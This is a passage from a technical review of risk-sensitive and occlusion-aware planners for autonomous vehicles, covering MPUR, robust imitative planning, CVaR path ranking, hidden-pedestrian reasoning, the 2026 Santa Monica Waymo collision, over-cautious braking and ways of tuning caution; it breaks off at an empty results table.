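The success rates don't separate these two kinds of collision, so UMBRELLA-P's seven-point deficit on NGSIM is poor evidence that pessimism makes motorway driving less safe. An engineer could test this by rerunning the failed scenes with following cars that brake after a realistic delay and counting the collisions that remain.

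### MPUR's uncertainty penalty

In the comparison by Diehl's team, an older planner called MPUR had the highest success rate on NGSIM, at 70%. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) trained it on 45 minutes of traffic-camera recordings containing 5,596 car journeys. MPUR applies caution during training rather than while driving. On the road it runs a single policy network, which takes far less computation than simulating many plans.

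Like UMBRELLA, it learns a traffic model with a latent variable for whatever the observation doesn't show. The policy then practises in imagined drives of $T$ steps and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[C(\hat s_{t+i}) + \lambda\, U(\hat s_{t+i})\right].$$

$C$ is the cost of being close to other cars or lane markings in the predicted scene $\hat s$. $U$ is the model's uncertainty, measured by running the model several times with Monte Carlo dropout and adding up the variances of its predictions. The latent draw stays fixed across these runs, so $U$ measures only epistemic uncertainty. It therefore does not penalize the policy for entering a scene where other drivers could do many different things, as long as the model has learned that range well.

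Without the penalty, the policy succeeded in none of its test drives. It chose actions with a predicted cost of 0.05, compared with 0.13 for MPUR, but the model's uncertainty about them was 1,081, compared with 0.4. The traffic model underestimated the cost of these actions, just as a critic can overrate a swerve that no driver tried.

The best version of MPUR succeeded in 74.8% of drives in the team's own test. Holding speed and direction constant succeeded in 16.2%, and single-step imitation in 7.3%. Predicting several futures mattered less than the penalty, since MPUR still succeeded in 69.1% of drives with a deterministic model.

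That small gain also depended on how the team trained the latent variable. Because the latent variable comes from the scene that followed, it can encode the effect of the ego vehicle's own braking. The model then responds too little when the policy brakes. Henaff and colleagues randomly replaced the latent variable with noise during training, which forced the model to use the action and raised success from 71.8% to 74.8%. Any planner that tests actions in a learned traffic model needs a check for this problem, such as keeping the latent draw fixed, changing the action and measuring how much the predicted scene changes.

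These tests also used replayed traffic, which the team chose because it had no realistic model of how human drivers would react.

### Robust imitative planning

A planner can use the worst-case rule without a reward or a critic. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained an ensemble of imitation models, each of which estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. Their method, robust imitative planning, searches for the path

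$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{y}} \min_k \log q_k(\mathbf{y} \mid \mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the observation, $\mathbf{y}$ is a path and $q_k$ is model $k$. A further term favours paths that end near the goal. Unlike UMBRELLA-P, this is a true worst-case rule, because it finds the least favourable model separately for each path.

The team also tried averaging the logarithms of the likelihoods across models instead of taking the minimum. Suppose three models give one path likelihoods of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.01, and give another path 0.20 each time. Taking the minimum favours the second path. An ordinary average slightly favours the first, at 0.207 to 0.200. Averaging logarithms is equivalent to taking the geometric mean, which is about 0.04 for the first path and 0.20 for the second, so it also favours the second. Under either of the team's rules, a path scores badly if any one model gives it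 a very low likelihood.

They trained in one CARLA town and tested on road layouts absent from that town. The table gives success rates from 70 drives through unusually angled turns, 40 on hills and 50 through roundabouts.

| Rule | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One imitation model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| Ensemble, most favourable model | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% |
| Ensemble, average of logarithms | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% |
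| Ensemble, least favourable model | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% |

Both cautious rules did better than the single model on all three layouts, but neither was clearly better than the other. Relying on the most favourable model worked very badly at roundabouts. Filos and colleagues note that the worst-case rule can fail if one model gives every action a low score, and they suggest CVaR as a less extreme alternative.

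Robust imitative planning still failed at more than half of the roundabouts. Choosing a path that all the models rate as acceptable helps only if such a path exists and is safe. When the models disagreed too much, an extended version requested an expert's demonstration and learned from it while driving. This raised the success rate but required many demonstrations and risked making the system forget earlier skills.

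In these tests, the models' disagreement four seconds before a crash was a useful warning sign. However, in the comparison by De Vita's team, an ensemble of the same kind of model was no better than chance at flagging scenes from new cities and weather. *Mimir* (2025), a paper on a later driving planner, also criticises the ensemble approach because engineers have to train and deploy several models.

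### Ranking paths by risk in 2026

Many current planners generate a set of candidate paths and use a separate network to choose one. This makes it easy to add a cautious rule, because engineers don't have to change the path generator.

*Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) applies CVaR to distances instead of returns. The planner samples several futures for the surrounding traffic and measures how far the distance to other cars falls short of a required safety distance in each one. For example, if the required distance is 3 metres and a path comes within 5, 4, 2.5, 1 and 0.5 metres of another car in five sampled futures, the shortfalls are 0, 0, 0.5, 2 and 2.5 metres. Their mean is 1 metre, but the average of the worst 40% is 2.25 metres, so a penalty based on CVaR favours moving away more strongly than one based on the mean.

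Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, rank paths with a combination of the rules above. They kept the path generator from DrivoR, an existing camera-based planner, and replaced the network that scores its 64 candidate paths. For each path, the new network imagines four versions of the future and predicts ten quantiles of the long-term outcome. CVaR is the average of the lowest two quantiles. With the team's settings, the final score works out as

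$$0.5 \times \text{mean} + 0.5 \times \text{CVaR} - 0.1 \times \text{spread across the four futures}.$$

A path with a mean of 6 and a CVaR of −4 gets a score of at most 1, while a path that always gives 5 gets a score of 5. The four futures come from a single network, so this rule mainly addresses aleatoric uncertainty. Training also needs a target outcome for every path in every future. The paper assumes these targets are available, although driving logs contain only one future for each scene.

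The table compares the two planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths in short simulations, and HUGSIM, a photorealistic closed-loop simulator.

| Test | DrivoR | RiSE-Drive |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, overall score | 93.1 | 94.2 |
| NAVSIM, time to collision | 96.2 | 98.4 |
| NAVSIM, progress | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| NAVSIM hard scenes, overall score | 48.3 | 51.3 |
| HUGSIM, average driving score | 35.7 | 39.5 |
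| HUGSIM, extreme scenes | 32.5 | 39.2 |

RiSE-Drive kept a larger time margin from other vehicles and lost little progress on NAVSIM. But in HUGSIM's easy scenes, road completion fell from 80.9 to 76.5, which suggests some unnecessary caution.

The risk-sensitive ranking rule accounts for only 0.7 points of the 3-point lead over DrivoR on hard scenes. When Zhao and colleagues added the parts of the new network one at a time, predicting a distribution of outcomes raised the score on these scenes from 49.2 to 50.6, and ranking by risk raised it to 51.3. On the standard NAVSIM test, ranking by risk added 0.3 points, which could be due to random variation in training.

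In *AlpaSafe*, Wang, Guo and Shi (2026) studied how to choose among eight paths from Alpamayo-1.5, the driving model that often failed to brake for stationary obstacles. By default, the system drives the first path Alpamayo generates. They ran 12,600 candidate paths in a simulator and recorded which ended in an at-fault collision or left the road. This gave their selector 289 examples of collisions and 496 of leaving the road, which would be rare in ordinary driving logs.

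The selector predicts a collision risk, an off-road risk and an overall score for each of the eight paths. It discards any path that another path beats on one risk without being worse on the other, which leaves about two paths on average. It then picks the remaining path with the highest overall score. For example, if three paths have collision and off-road risks of (2, 3), (4, 5) and (1, 6), it discards the second, because the first is better on both, and picks whichever of the other two has the higher overall score. The rule has no upper limit on risk, so the car still drives one of the paths even if all eight are dangerous.

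On 525 scenes, 4.93% of the selector's choices ended in a collision or off the road, compared with 6.41% for the default path and 6.10% for a path picked at random. The selector takes less than a millisecond, whereas simulating a single candidate path takes almost two minutes.

A version of the selector that received only the shape of each path, with no information about the scene, still reduced the rate to about 5.65%. So roughly half of the improvement came from avoiding paths that tend to be bad regardless of the scene. The full selector recovered only about 16% of the difference in overall score between the default path and the best of the eight.

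Wang and colleagues call these results exploratory because they settled on the selection rule after analysing outcomes on the same scenes. They also tested only single choices; the selector did not choose again as the car drove on. A selector that reduces failures in one decision may have a different effect over a whole drive, where each choice determines which paths are available next.

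## Planning for road users the car cannot see

Pessimistic rules for choosing actions work only if the predicted outcomes include a bad one. A prediction network forecasts paths only for road users that the sensors have detected. On a street with a parked van and nobody in view, it forecasts no pedestrian, so CVaR has no collision to include in its average, and the members of an ensemble have no pedestrian forecasts that could differ.

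Parked vans are common in driving logs, so critics can agree on the value of passing one and all be wrong. More recordings of uneventful passes would only bring their estimates closer together.

The planner therefore has to represent what might be in the space the car can't observe. If the sensors detected a pedestrian walking behind the van, the planner can use that earlier detection. They can't have detected a pedestrian who was already there, so the planner can only estimate whether someone might be present from the size of the hidden area and the kind of place it is.

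### A safe speed past the van

The simplest precaution is to drive slowly enough to stop before the point where somebody could emerge. If that point is $d$ metres ahead, the car takes $t$ seconds to react and it brakes at $a$, its speed $v$ has to satisfy

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v_{\max} = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}.$$

A car that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 15 metres from a speed of up to about 10.7 m/s, and within 8 metres from up to about 7.2 m/s. At 12 m/s, the speed of most drivers in the van example, it needs 18 metres.

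The limit keeps falling as the car approaches and reaches zero at the van, so a car that followed it literally would never get past. In practice a pedestrian needs time to cover the gap between the van and the car's path. If the gap is $w$ metres wide and they move at $u$ m/s, they take $w/u$ seconds. The car avoids hitting them head-on if it can stop in time or if its front has already gone by. One of these is always possible when

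$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{w}{u} - t\right).$$

For a gap of 1.5 metres and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s, this gives a limit of 6 m/s. Moving the car half a metre further from the van raises the limit to 10 m/s and gives the sensors a better view behind it. But a child running at 3 m/s crosses the 1.5-metre gap in half a second, which is the car's reaction time, so no speed is safe. If the car can't move over, it has to accept some risk or stop, and the right choice depends on how likely it is that a child is there.

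### Updating a belief about a hidden pedestrian

Say the car starts with a 10% belief that somebody is behind the van, and that anyone there would have appeared by now with probability 0.6. If nobody has appeared, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.4 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.043,$$

so the belief falls to about 4%. The result depends heavily on the 0.6. Somebody unloading the van may stay behind it for minutes, and if the probability of appearing is only 0.1, the belief barely moves, from 10% to 9%. Evidence can also push it up. If a ball rolls out in 5% of cases with a hidden child and 0.01% of cases without one, seeing a ball raises the belief from 4% to about 96%.

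A planner can use the belief to decide whether waiting is worthwhile. Suppose the penalty is 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 for a collision, and a pedestrian who is still hidden when the car passes has a 3% chance of stepping in front of it. With an initial belief of 10% that a pedestrian is there, passing immediately has an expected penalty of 0.10 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 3. Slowing down has an expected penalty of 1 for the lost second, 1.2 for the 4% chance that a pedestrian is there and stays hidden, and about 0.2 for the chance that a pedestrian appears and the car waits three more seconds. The total is 2.4, so the car should slow down. On a quieter street with an initial belief of 5%, the expected penalty is 1.5 for passing immediately and 1.7 for slowing down, so the car should carry on.

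Belief-based planners extend this calculation to many actions, hidden states and later observations, using a partially observable Markov decision process. Some place "phantom" road users in the hidden areas. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) describe this approach in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments* and warn that such planners often need powerful onboard computers. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026) add in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* that the faster solvers are unreliable for rare events because they sample possible futures. In the example above, passing immediately has a 0.3% chance of a collision, so 100 sampled futures would contain no collision 74% of the time.

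Wang's team compared only methods fast enough to use while driving and did not test a belief-based planner. The other experiments below don't test one either, so they give no evidence on whether such a planner is worth the extra computation.

### Road users who went out of sight

Many camera-based planners stop accounting for road users soon after they go out of view. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondSight*, attribute this partly to the training labels. They estimate that about 30% of the road users in nuScenes are completely hidden at any given moment. The standard procedure discards labels for objects with no lidar or radar returns, so a network that correctly keeps track of a hidden pedestrian is penalized for a false detection.

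The team filled in the missing labels by interpolating between sightings, or by extending a road user's movement for a short time after the last sighting. This raised the number of labelled boxes from 932,000 to 1.33 million. They then added a memory to SparseDrive, the planner that also responded to irrelevant road users in the *CADET* tests. For each new frame, one part of the network predicts where each known road user is now without using the camera images. A second part updates the estimates from the images. A third keeps the more confident of the two estimates for each road user and refines it.

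The new labels mattered as much as the memory. With the standard labels, the detection score for hidden road users, which runs from 0 to 1, stayed at zero even after the memory was added. With the new labels, SparseDrive scored 0.021 without the memory, and BeyondSight, which has it, scored 0.249. BeyondSight still misses or misplaces many hidden road users, and it scored higher on visible ones, at 0.421. The memory needs very little computation, so the planner ran at about six frames per second with or without it.

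To test whether this helps planning, the team selected 600 moments when a hidden, moving road user would come within 12 metres of the ego vehicle's planned path in the next four seconds. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's fell from 0.64 to 0.56 metres, and the collision rate fell from 0.163 to 0.08.

The collision result is weaker than it looks. The paper gives its other collision rates as percentages, and 0.163% of 600 is about one collision, so the halving is based on very few collisions. The planner also never controlled the car. The test only checked its plans against the recording, so it doesn't show how the car would have performed if it had followed them.

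BeyondSight's remembered positions become unreliable when a person does something unexpected out of sight. The filled-in labels assume fairly smooth movement, so if a child walks behind the van and stops, the network may place them further along the pavement. Papais and colleagues list such drift as a limitation. The memory also holds no position for a pedestrian the sensors never detected.

### Allowing for everyone who could be there

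A planner can account for road users the car has never observed by computing a reachable set, which contains every position a hidden road user could occupy at a given time. If pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s, someone behind a van could be up to 3 metres outside the hidden area after 1.5 seconds. A planner that can avoid the whole set can avoid any hidden pedestrian who moves no faster than 2 m/s.

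Past observations shrink the set of possible positions. If a stretch of pavement was visible and empty one second ago, anybody there now must have come from outside it, so only the 2 metres nearest a hidden area can be occupied. But the method only separates possible positions from impossible ones, so a person standing still behind the van stays possible however long the car watches, whereas a belief would assign that person a lower probability over time.

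Many planners apply reachable sets as a last check on a finished plan, which can produce sudden braking. Nyberg and colleagues build them into the planning itself. Their contingency planner prepares different responses for what the car may later detect. It replans every 0.2 seconds as follows:

1. It samples possible speed profiles for the next stretch of road, and works out how far ahead the car would be able to see at the end of each.
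2. It discards any profile that would hit a visible vehicle, assuming that the vehicle moves as predicted and nobody new appears.
3. It discards any profile that ends where the car could no longer brake safely for everything in the reachable set.
4. It extends the cheapest remaining profiles in the same way, up to five seconds ahead, and chooses the one with the lowest total cost.

If no profile remains, the car brakes using the fallback it checked in the previous cycle. The planner minimizes the squared jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) plus the squared difference from the desired speed, so it tends to slow down gently and early.

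The team tested this in a simulation of a car driving over the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a desired speed of 15 m/s. The view ahead shrinks from 50 metres to 15. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a braking limit of 5 m/s², the stopping formula gives a safe speed of about 11.3 m/s at the crest.

| Planner | Nothing behind the crest | Stopped vehicle behind the crest |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only visible vehicles | Keeps its speed | Can't stop in time |
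| Reachable sets as a final check | Brakes hard, speeds up, then slows again | Stops just in time |
| Contingency planner | Slows down early and smoothly | Stops |

The final check was enough to avoid the collision, but the contingency planner drove more smoothly, which also matters for safety when another car is following.

This is one scene, with no pedestrians and no steering. The guarantee assumes that the car correctly detects everything in its line of sight, and that hidden road users stay within the assumed limits on speed and acceleration. The van is also a harder case than the crest, because a pedestrian can emerge from behind the van when the car is only 3 metres away, while a stopped vehicle beyond the crest comes into view at 15 metres.

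### Limiting the probability of a collision

Wang and colleagues limit the probability of a collision, since ruling out every collision may be impossible without stopping. Before the drive, they simulate many runs from each combination of position and speed. In each run, the car keeps its speed and brakes only if a pedestrian becomes visible. The share of runs without a collision is the safety probability $\Psi$.

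While driving, the car looks up $\Psi$ for its current position $p$ and speed $v$. If $\Psi$ is below the target $1 - \epsilon$, the car makes the smallest change to its planned acceleration $u$ that satisfies

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dv}\,u + \frac{d\Psi}{dp}\,v \ \ge\ -0.2\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big).$$

The left side is how quickly the safety probability changes. If $\Psi$ is 0.8 and the target is 0.9, $\Psi$ has to rise by at least 0.02 per second. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, and each extra m/s lowers $\Psi$ by 0.05 and each metre closer lowers it by 0.01. The car then has to brake at 2.4 m/s² or more. Near the crossing point, speeding up can become safer because it gets the car out of the way sooner.

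The team tested the method in CARLA with pedestrians who walk out from behind a parked truck at random times. The table shows the share of 50 runs without a collision, and the travel time, for three starting distances and speeds.

| Method | 180 m, 2 m/s | 120 m, 6 m/s | 60 m, 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability limit | 98%, 26.9 s | 98%, 23.5 s | 100%, 11.2 s |
| Brake whenever any risk exists | 100%, 55.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 98%, 22.6 s |
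| Always stop before crossing | 96%, 34.6 s | 96%, 28.8 s | 98%, 25.3 s |
| Reachable sets | 94%, 38.3 s | 90%, 29.2 s | 82%, 27.5 s |
| TransFuser (learned planner) | 53%, 33.8 s | 70%, 19.1 s | 80%, 8.3 s |

The probability limit met its targets of 90% or 95% and was much faster than the other cautious methods, but it was safer than most of them by only one or two runs. The team used TransFuser as released, and it did far worse, possibly because the scene differed from its training data.

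The planner based on reachable sets still had collisions, which the team attributes to an inaccurate model of how the car moves. Its worst-case guarantee applies only to the car as modeled, and the real car may take longer to stop than the model predicts.

This comparison favours the probability limit because the pedestrians in the test appeared at times drawn from the same distribution that the team used to calculate $\Psi$, and all of them walked at 1 m/s. On a real street, nobody knows that distribution, and a table calculated for adults walking at 1 m/s would be too optimistic for children running outside a school.

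### A risk map learned from invented traffic

Human drivers slow down at blind junctions, and a planner might learn to do the same from logs. But the logs contain few cases in which a hidden road user appeared, and they often omit whatever made the driver slow down. *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (Jia, Su and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing road users.

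The researchers started with 1,000 Waymo scenes and placed imaginary vehicles in the parts of lanes that the ego vehicle couldn't observe. They generated these vehicles' movements with a diffusion model, steering them towards the ego vehicle and penalising departures from the road. They then scored every half-metre square of the map for how much traffic might pass through it and how likely a collision there was. They trained a network to predict these scores from the map and the visible area, without access to the imaginary vehicles. The network runs in about 7 milliseconds.

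The planner adds $R v^2$ to its cost at each point of the path, where $R$ is the predicted risk and $v$ is the speed. Halving the speed cuts this cost to a quarter, and the reduction is largest where the risk is high, so the car slows down most there.

The test used 100 other Waymo scenes in which a hidden road user did interact with the car. Each planner controlled only the car's speed along its recorded path. A frame is critical if the car is less than three seconds from a collision.

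| Planner | Shortest time to collision | Critical frames | Risk score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores hidden traffic | 3.59 s | 16.3 | 1.38 |
| Predicts paths for hidden vehicles | 4.32 s | 14.4 | 1.24 |
| Reachable sets | 4.37 s | 10.6 | 0.30 |
| Risk map, original logs only | 4.91 s | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Risk map, with imaginary vehicles | 7.72 s | 5.4 | 0.68 |

The imaginary vehicles account for most of the improvement in time to collision, which suggests that ordinary logs contain too few examples of danger from unseen road users. The planner that used reachable sets had by far the best risk score. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is because it drove conservatively and the score penalises speed.

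The same doubt applies to the risk map's lead. A slower car usually has more time before a collision, and the paper gives no figures for travel time or progress, so the car using the map may have judged the danger better or only driven more slowly. The other traffic also repeated its recorded movements whatever the car did. Most importantly for the parked van example, the imaginary road users are vehicles in lanes, so the map has no training examples of a child stepping out between parked cars.

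### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed public account is a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

The Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and was driving away empty at 17 mph (7.6 m/s). Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked towards its front and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

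The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. The car could have accelerated gently from 15 to 17 mph in that distance, so we can't tell from these facts whether it had been speeding in the school zone.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its own model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The company says this difference demonstrates its safety benefit.

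The model's human driver starts at the Waymo car's speed of 17 mph, so the model compares reactions but can't show whether that speed was appropriate. This is the main objection in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* by Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in self-driving safety. Koopman argues that a careful driver would have slowed down before the child was visible, because drivers should expect children to appear between cars at school drop-off. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road-safety regulator, calls on Waymo to release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged.

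Waymo's figures give a rough idea of how much the approach speed mattered. With steady braking, the square of the speed falls in proportion to the distance covered. The car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph, so the square of its speed fell by 289 − 36 = 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at √253, or about 16 mph. A human driver with the slower reactions in Waymo's model, braking equally hard, could have stopped in time from about 12 mph.

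The published speeds are rounded, so this doesn't prove that driving 1 mph slower would have prevented the collision. But it supports Koopman's point that a modest reduction in speed beforehand can matter as much as very fast reactions. Waymo may well be right that its car did better than a human would have starting from 17 mph.

The girl got out on the side facing away from the Waymo car, so her own vehicle probably hid her from the start. In that case, a memory like BeyondSight's would not have helped. A belief-based planner could have slowed down if its starting belief had accounted for the school, the time of day and the queue of cars with children getting out. Waymo hasn't publicly explained how its planner chose 17 mph.

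NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, opened its investigation on January 28 to examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". Its opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. It says the girl ran from behind a double-parked SUV, while the later NTSB account, based on video, places her between cars in a queue. NHTSA also asked Waymo how its cars detect school zones and groups of children, but the answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply.

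The NTSB's page still listed no probable cause in September 2026, and a search found no outcome from the NHTSA investigation. In November, NHTSA opened a recall query into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behave around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026), but that query is separate from the investigation of this collision.

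## Setting the level of caution and adding a safety check

Engineers have to choose how cautious a learned planner should be. Driving a little slower past a school adds a few seconds and can prevent an injury, but a planner that was equally cautious everywhere would create new dangers, because the people around the car have to react to it. Many engineers also add a separate check that can override the planner.

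### When caution makes driving worse

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, studied the freezing robot problem, in which a robot moving through a crowd stops because every path looks unsafe. Suppose a planner predicts each pedestrian separately and allows for an error of 0.5 m/s to either side. Four seconds ahead, each pedestrian could be anywhere in a band 4 metres wide, so a few pedestrians are enough to block every path.

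Better predictions help only in sparse crowds. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) showed that a robot can freeze even with exact information about where each person intends to walk. If four people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, although in reality they would cooperate by moving aside. Trautman tested the effect of modelling this cooperation in 488 runs in a university dining hall. A planner that accounted for people making room did about as well as a human operator at nearly one person per square metre. A planner that did not account for this behaved unsafely more than three times as often, since a robot that finds no clear path may swerve instead of freezing. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

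Excessive caution also causes problems when it doesn't stop the robot completely. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) cites an experiment in which performance became three times worse as crowd density rose from 0.2 to 0.55 people per square metre, and gives a car creeping across an intersection as a driving example. In the left turn, a planner that assumes no oncoming driver will slow down may wait indefinitely in steady traffic. SPLT, which plans for the worst response its traffic model generates, often stood still in one CARLA test. Relying too heavily on cooperation is also dangerous, as shown by the Waymax policy trained among drivers who always stopped in time.

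### Braking, blocking and the crash data

Abrupt braking has injured people. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) closed an investigation into Cruise's 1,194 robotaxis. The regulator analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise cars had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Some of the hard braking was justified, so the number of events doesn't show how often the software was wrong.

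According to the NHTSA recall document, a Cruise car could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. The software might predict the follower's path incorrectly, or react to a supposed danger ahead without accounting for the follower.

NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) describes a similar problem in a fleet of 258. Zoox cars contributed to four collisions, all involving vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox conceded in its recall notice that its software "may have reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". According to NHTSA, the triggers included a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. Both companies updated their software. Neither investigation summary gives the miles driven, so we can't compare the crash rates with that of human drivers.

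Waymo publishes its mileage, so its crash rates can be compared with those of human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Per mile, driverless Waymo cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. Judging which crashes were reportable was subjective, but this is good evidence that a cautious fleet doesn't have to be hit from behind more often than human drivers are.

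Waymo's own figures, which cover 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, show the same pattern for crashes with injuries.

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Waymo reports a smaller reduction in front-to-rear crashes than in any other type it lists. They account for about half of its injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Hard braking may cause some of them, but the count also includes crashes in which someone hit a Waymo car that had stopped normally. A careful planner can prevent most of its own mistakes but has much less control over an inattentive driver behind it.

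A stopped car can also do harm without a crash. NHTSA found no crashes or injuries in the Cruise immobilisations it reviewed, but concluded that the risk depends heavily on where the car stops and how easily others can see it. In July 2026, NHTSA identified a pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) quotes the agency's letter, which describes cars that "blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters" and others that drove into active emergency scenes. More caution might have kept cars out of those scenes but made them block emergency crews more often.

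### The settings that control caution

Most of the methods in the earlier sections have at least one number that makes the planner more or less cautious.

| Setting | More cautious when | To change it |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weights in the reward | Larger, up to a point | Retrain |
| Multiplier $k$ in the lower confidence bound | Larger | Adjust while driving, if the planner applies it then |
| Tail fraction $\beta$ in CVaR | Smaller | Adjust while driving, if the planner applies it then |
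| Uncertainty threshold | Lower | Usually retrain |
| Limit on expected safety cost | Lower | Usually retrain |
| Assumed braking of the car ahead | Harder | Adjust in the safety check |

Some of these settings produce cautious driving only indirectly. Lowering the threshold in UNREST, from Li and colleagues, makes it treat more moments as uncertain and imitate the logged driver in them, which is cautious only if that driver was. The threshold also determines how the training data are labelled, so changing it only on the road would put the model in situations it wasn't trained for. The table omits the weight of the CQL penalty because staying near the data isn't the same as caution.

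Engineers can judge penalty weights most easily by working out how much delay the planner should accept to reduce the risk of a collision. If the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 1 point for each second of delay, the planner should wait up to one second to remove a 0.1% chance of a collision. If that seems too reckless or too timid, engineers can change the weights before training anything. The trained planner may still not follow this trade-off, as Toyota's experiment with three crash penalties showed.

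### Choosing a setting without road trials

Engineers can compare caution settings in a simulator, provided the other drivers react to the car being tested. Tuning in replayed traffic could favour too little caution, because cars that don't react can hit a cautious car from behind, as happened with UMBRELLA's pessimistic version.

Suppose engineers test four values of $k$ on the same 1,000 simulated left turns, with these invented results. The last two columns add collisions to the average wait per turn, counting each collision as 1,000 seconds of delay in the first and 100,000 in the second.

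| $k$ | Collisions | Average wait | Total cost at 1,000 s | Total cost at 100,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 4 s | 16 s | 1,204 s |
| 0.5 | 3 | 7 s | 10 s | 307 s |
| 1 | 2 | 15 s | 17 s | 215 s |
| 2 | 2 | 60 s | 62 s | 260 s |

The best $k$ is 0.5 at the lower penalty and 1 at the higher one. But the choice of 1 depends on the difference between three collisions and two, which could easily be chance. The engineers would need many more simulated turns before relying on it, preferably concentrated on close gaps, where the settings lead to different decisions.

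Developers tuning the level of caution should also count hard stops, rear-end collisions and time spent blocking a lane, or they will overlook the harm that caution causes. They should then confirm the chosen setting on scenes they didn't use for tuning, because the best of many noisy results is partly due to luck.

Engineers can check for excessive caution without a simulator by running the planner on ordinary driving logs and counting how often it would have braked hard where the human passed without trouble. The acceptable rate is very low. A planner that decides ten times a second makes 360,000 decisions in ten hours, so one false alarm per 10,000 decisions would mean 36 in that time. Logs are much less useful for detecting too little caution, because they contain so few dangerous outcomes. Engineers can therefore use logs alone to rule out settings that are too cautious, but not to establish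 that the remaining settings are safe.

### Learning with a limit on safety cost

Constrained offline learning replaces the penalty weight with a limit. The planner learns two separate totals from the logs, reward and safety cost, and solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le \kappa,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected total reward of a drive, $J_c$ is its expected total safety cost and $\kappa$ is the limit. People may find it easier to agree on a limit than on a weight.

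Many methods still use a weight internally but adjust it automatically. They maximise $J_r - \lambda(J_c - \kappa)$ and update the weight $\lambda$ during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_c - \kappa)\big).$$

Here $\hat J_c$ is the current estimate of the cost and $\eta$ is a step size. If the weight $\lambda$ is 2, $\eta$ is 0.5, the limit is 1 and the estimated cost is 1.4, the weight rises to 2.2. If the estimated cost then falls to 0.6, the weight returns to 2.0.

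In offline training, $\hat J_c$ comes from a critic trained on the logs. If that critic underestimates the danger of an action no driver in the logs took, the planner can meet the limit during training but exceed it on the road.

An early driving example is FUSION (2023), the planner from Lin and colleagues that takes both a target return and a target cost. It extends an ordinary sequence model by learning to predict the next scene, reward and cost as well as the action. It also learns to represent two scenes similarly when they lead to similar rewards, costs and next scenes, which should discourage it from relying on irrelevant details.

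The team trained it on 2,000 drives by rule-based drivers with varying levels of aggression, recorded in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator. A collision or leaving the road added a cost of 1 and ended the drive, and each step of speeding added a small cost. The constrained baselines had a cost limit of 1 per drive. The team then tested all the planners in similar traffic and in traffic 1.5 times as dense.

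| Planner | Cost, similar traffic | Success, similar traffic | Cost, denser traffic | Success, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
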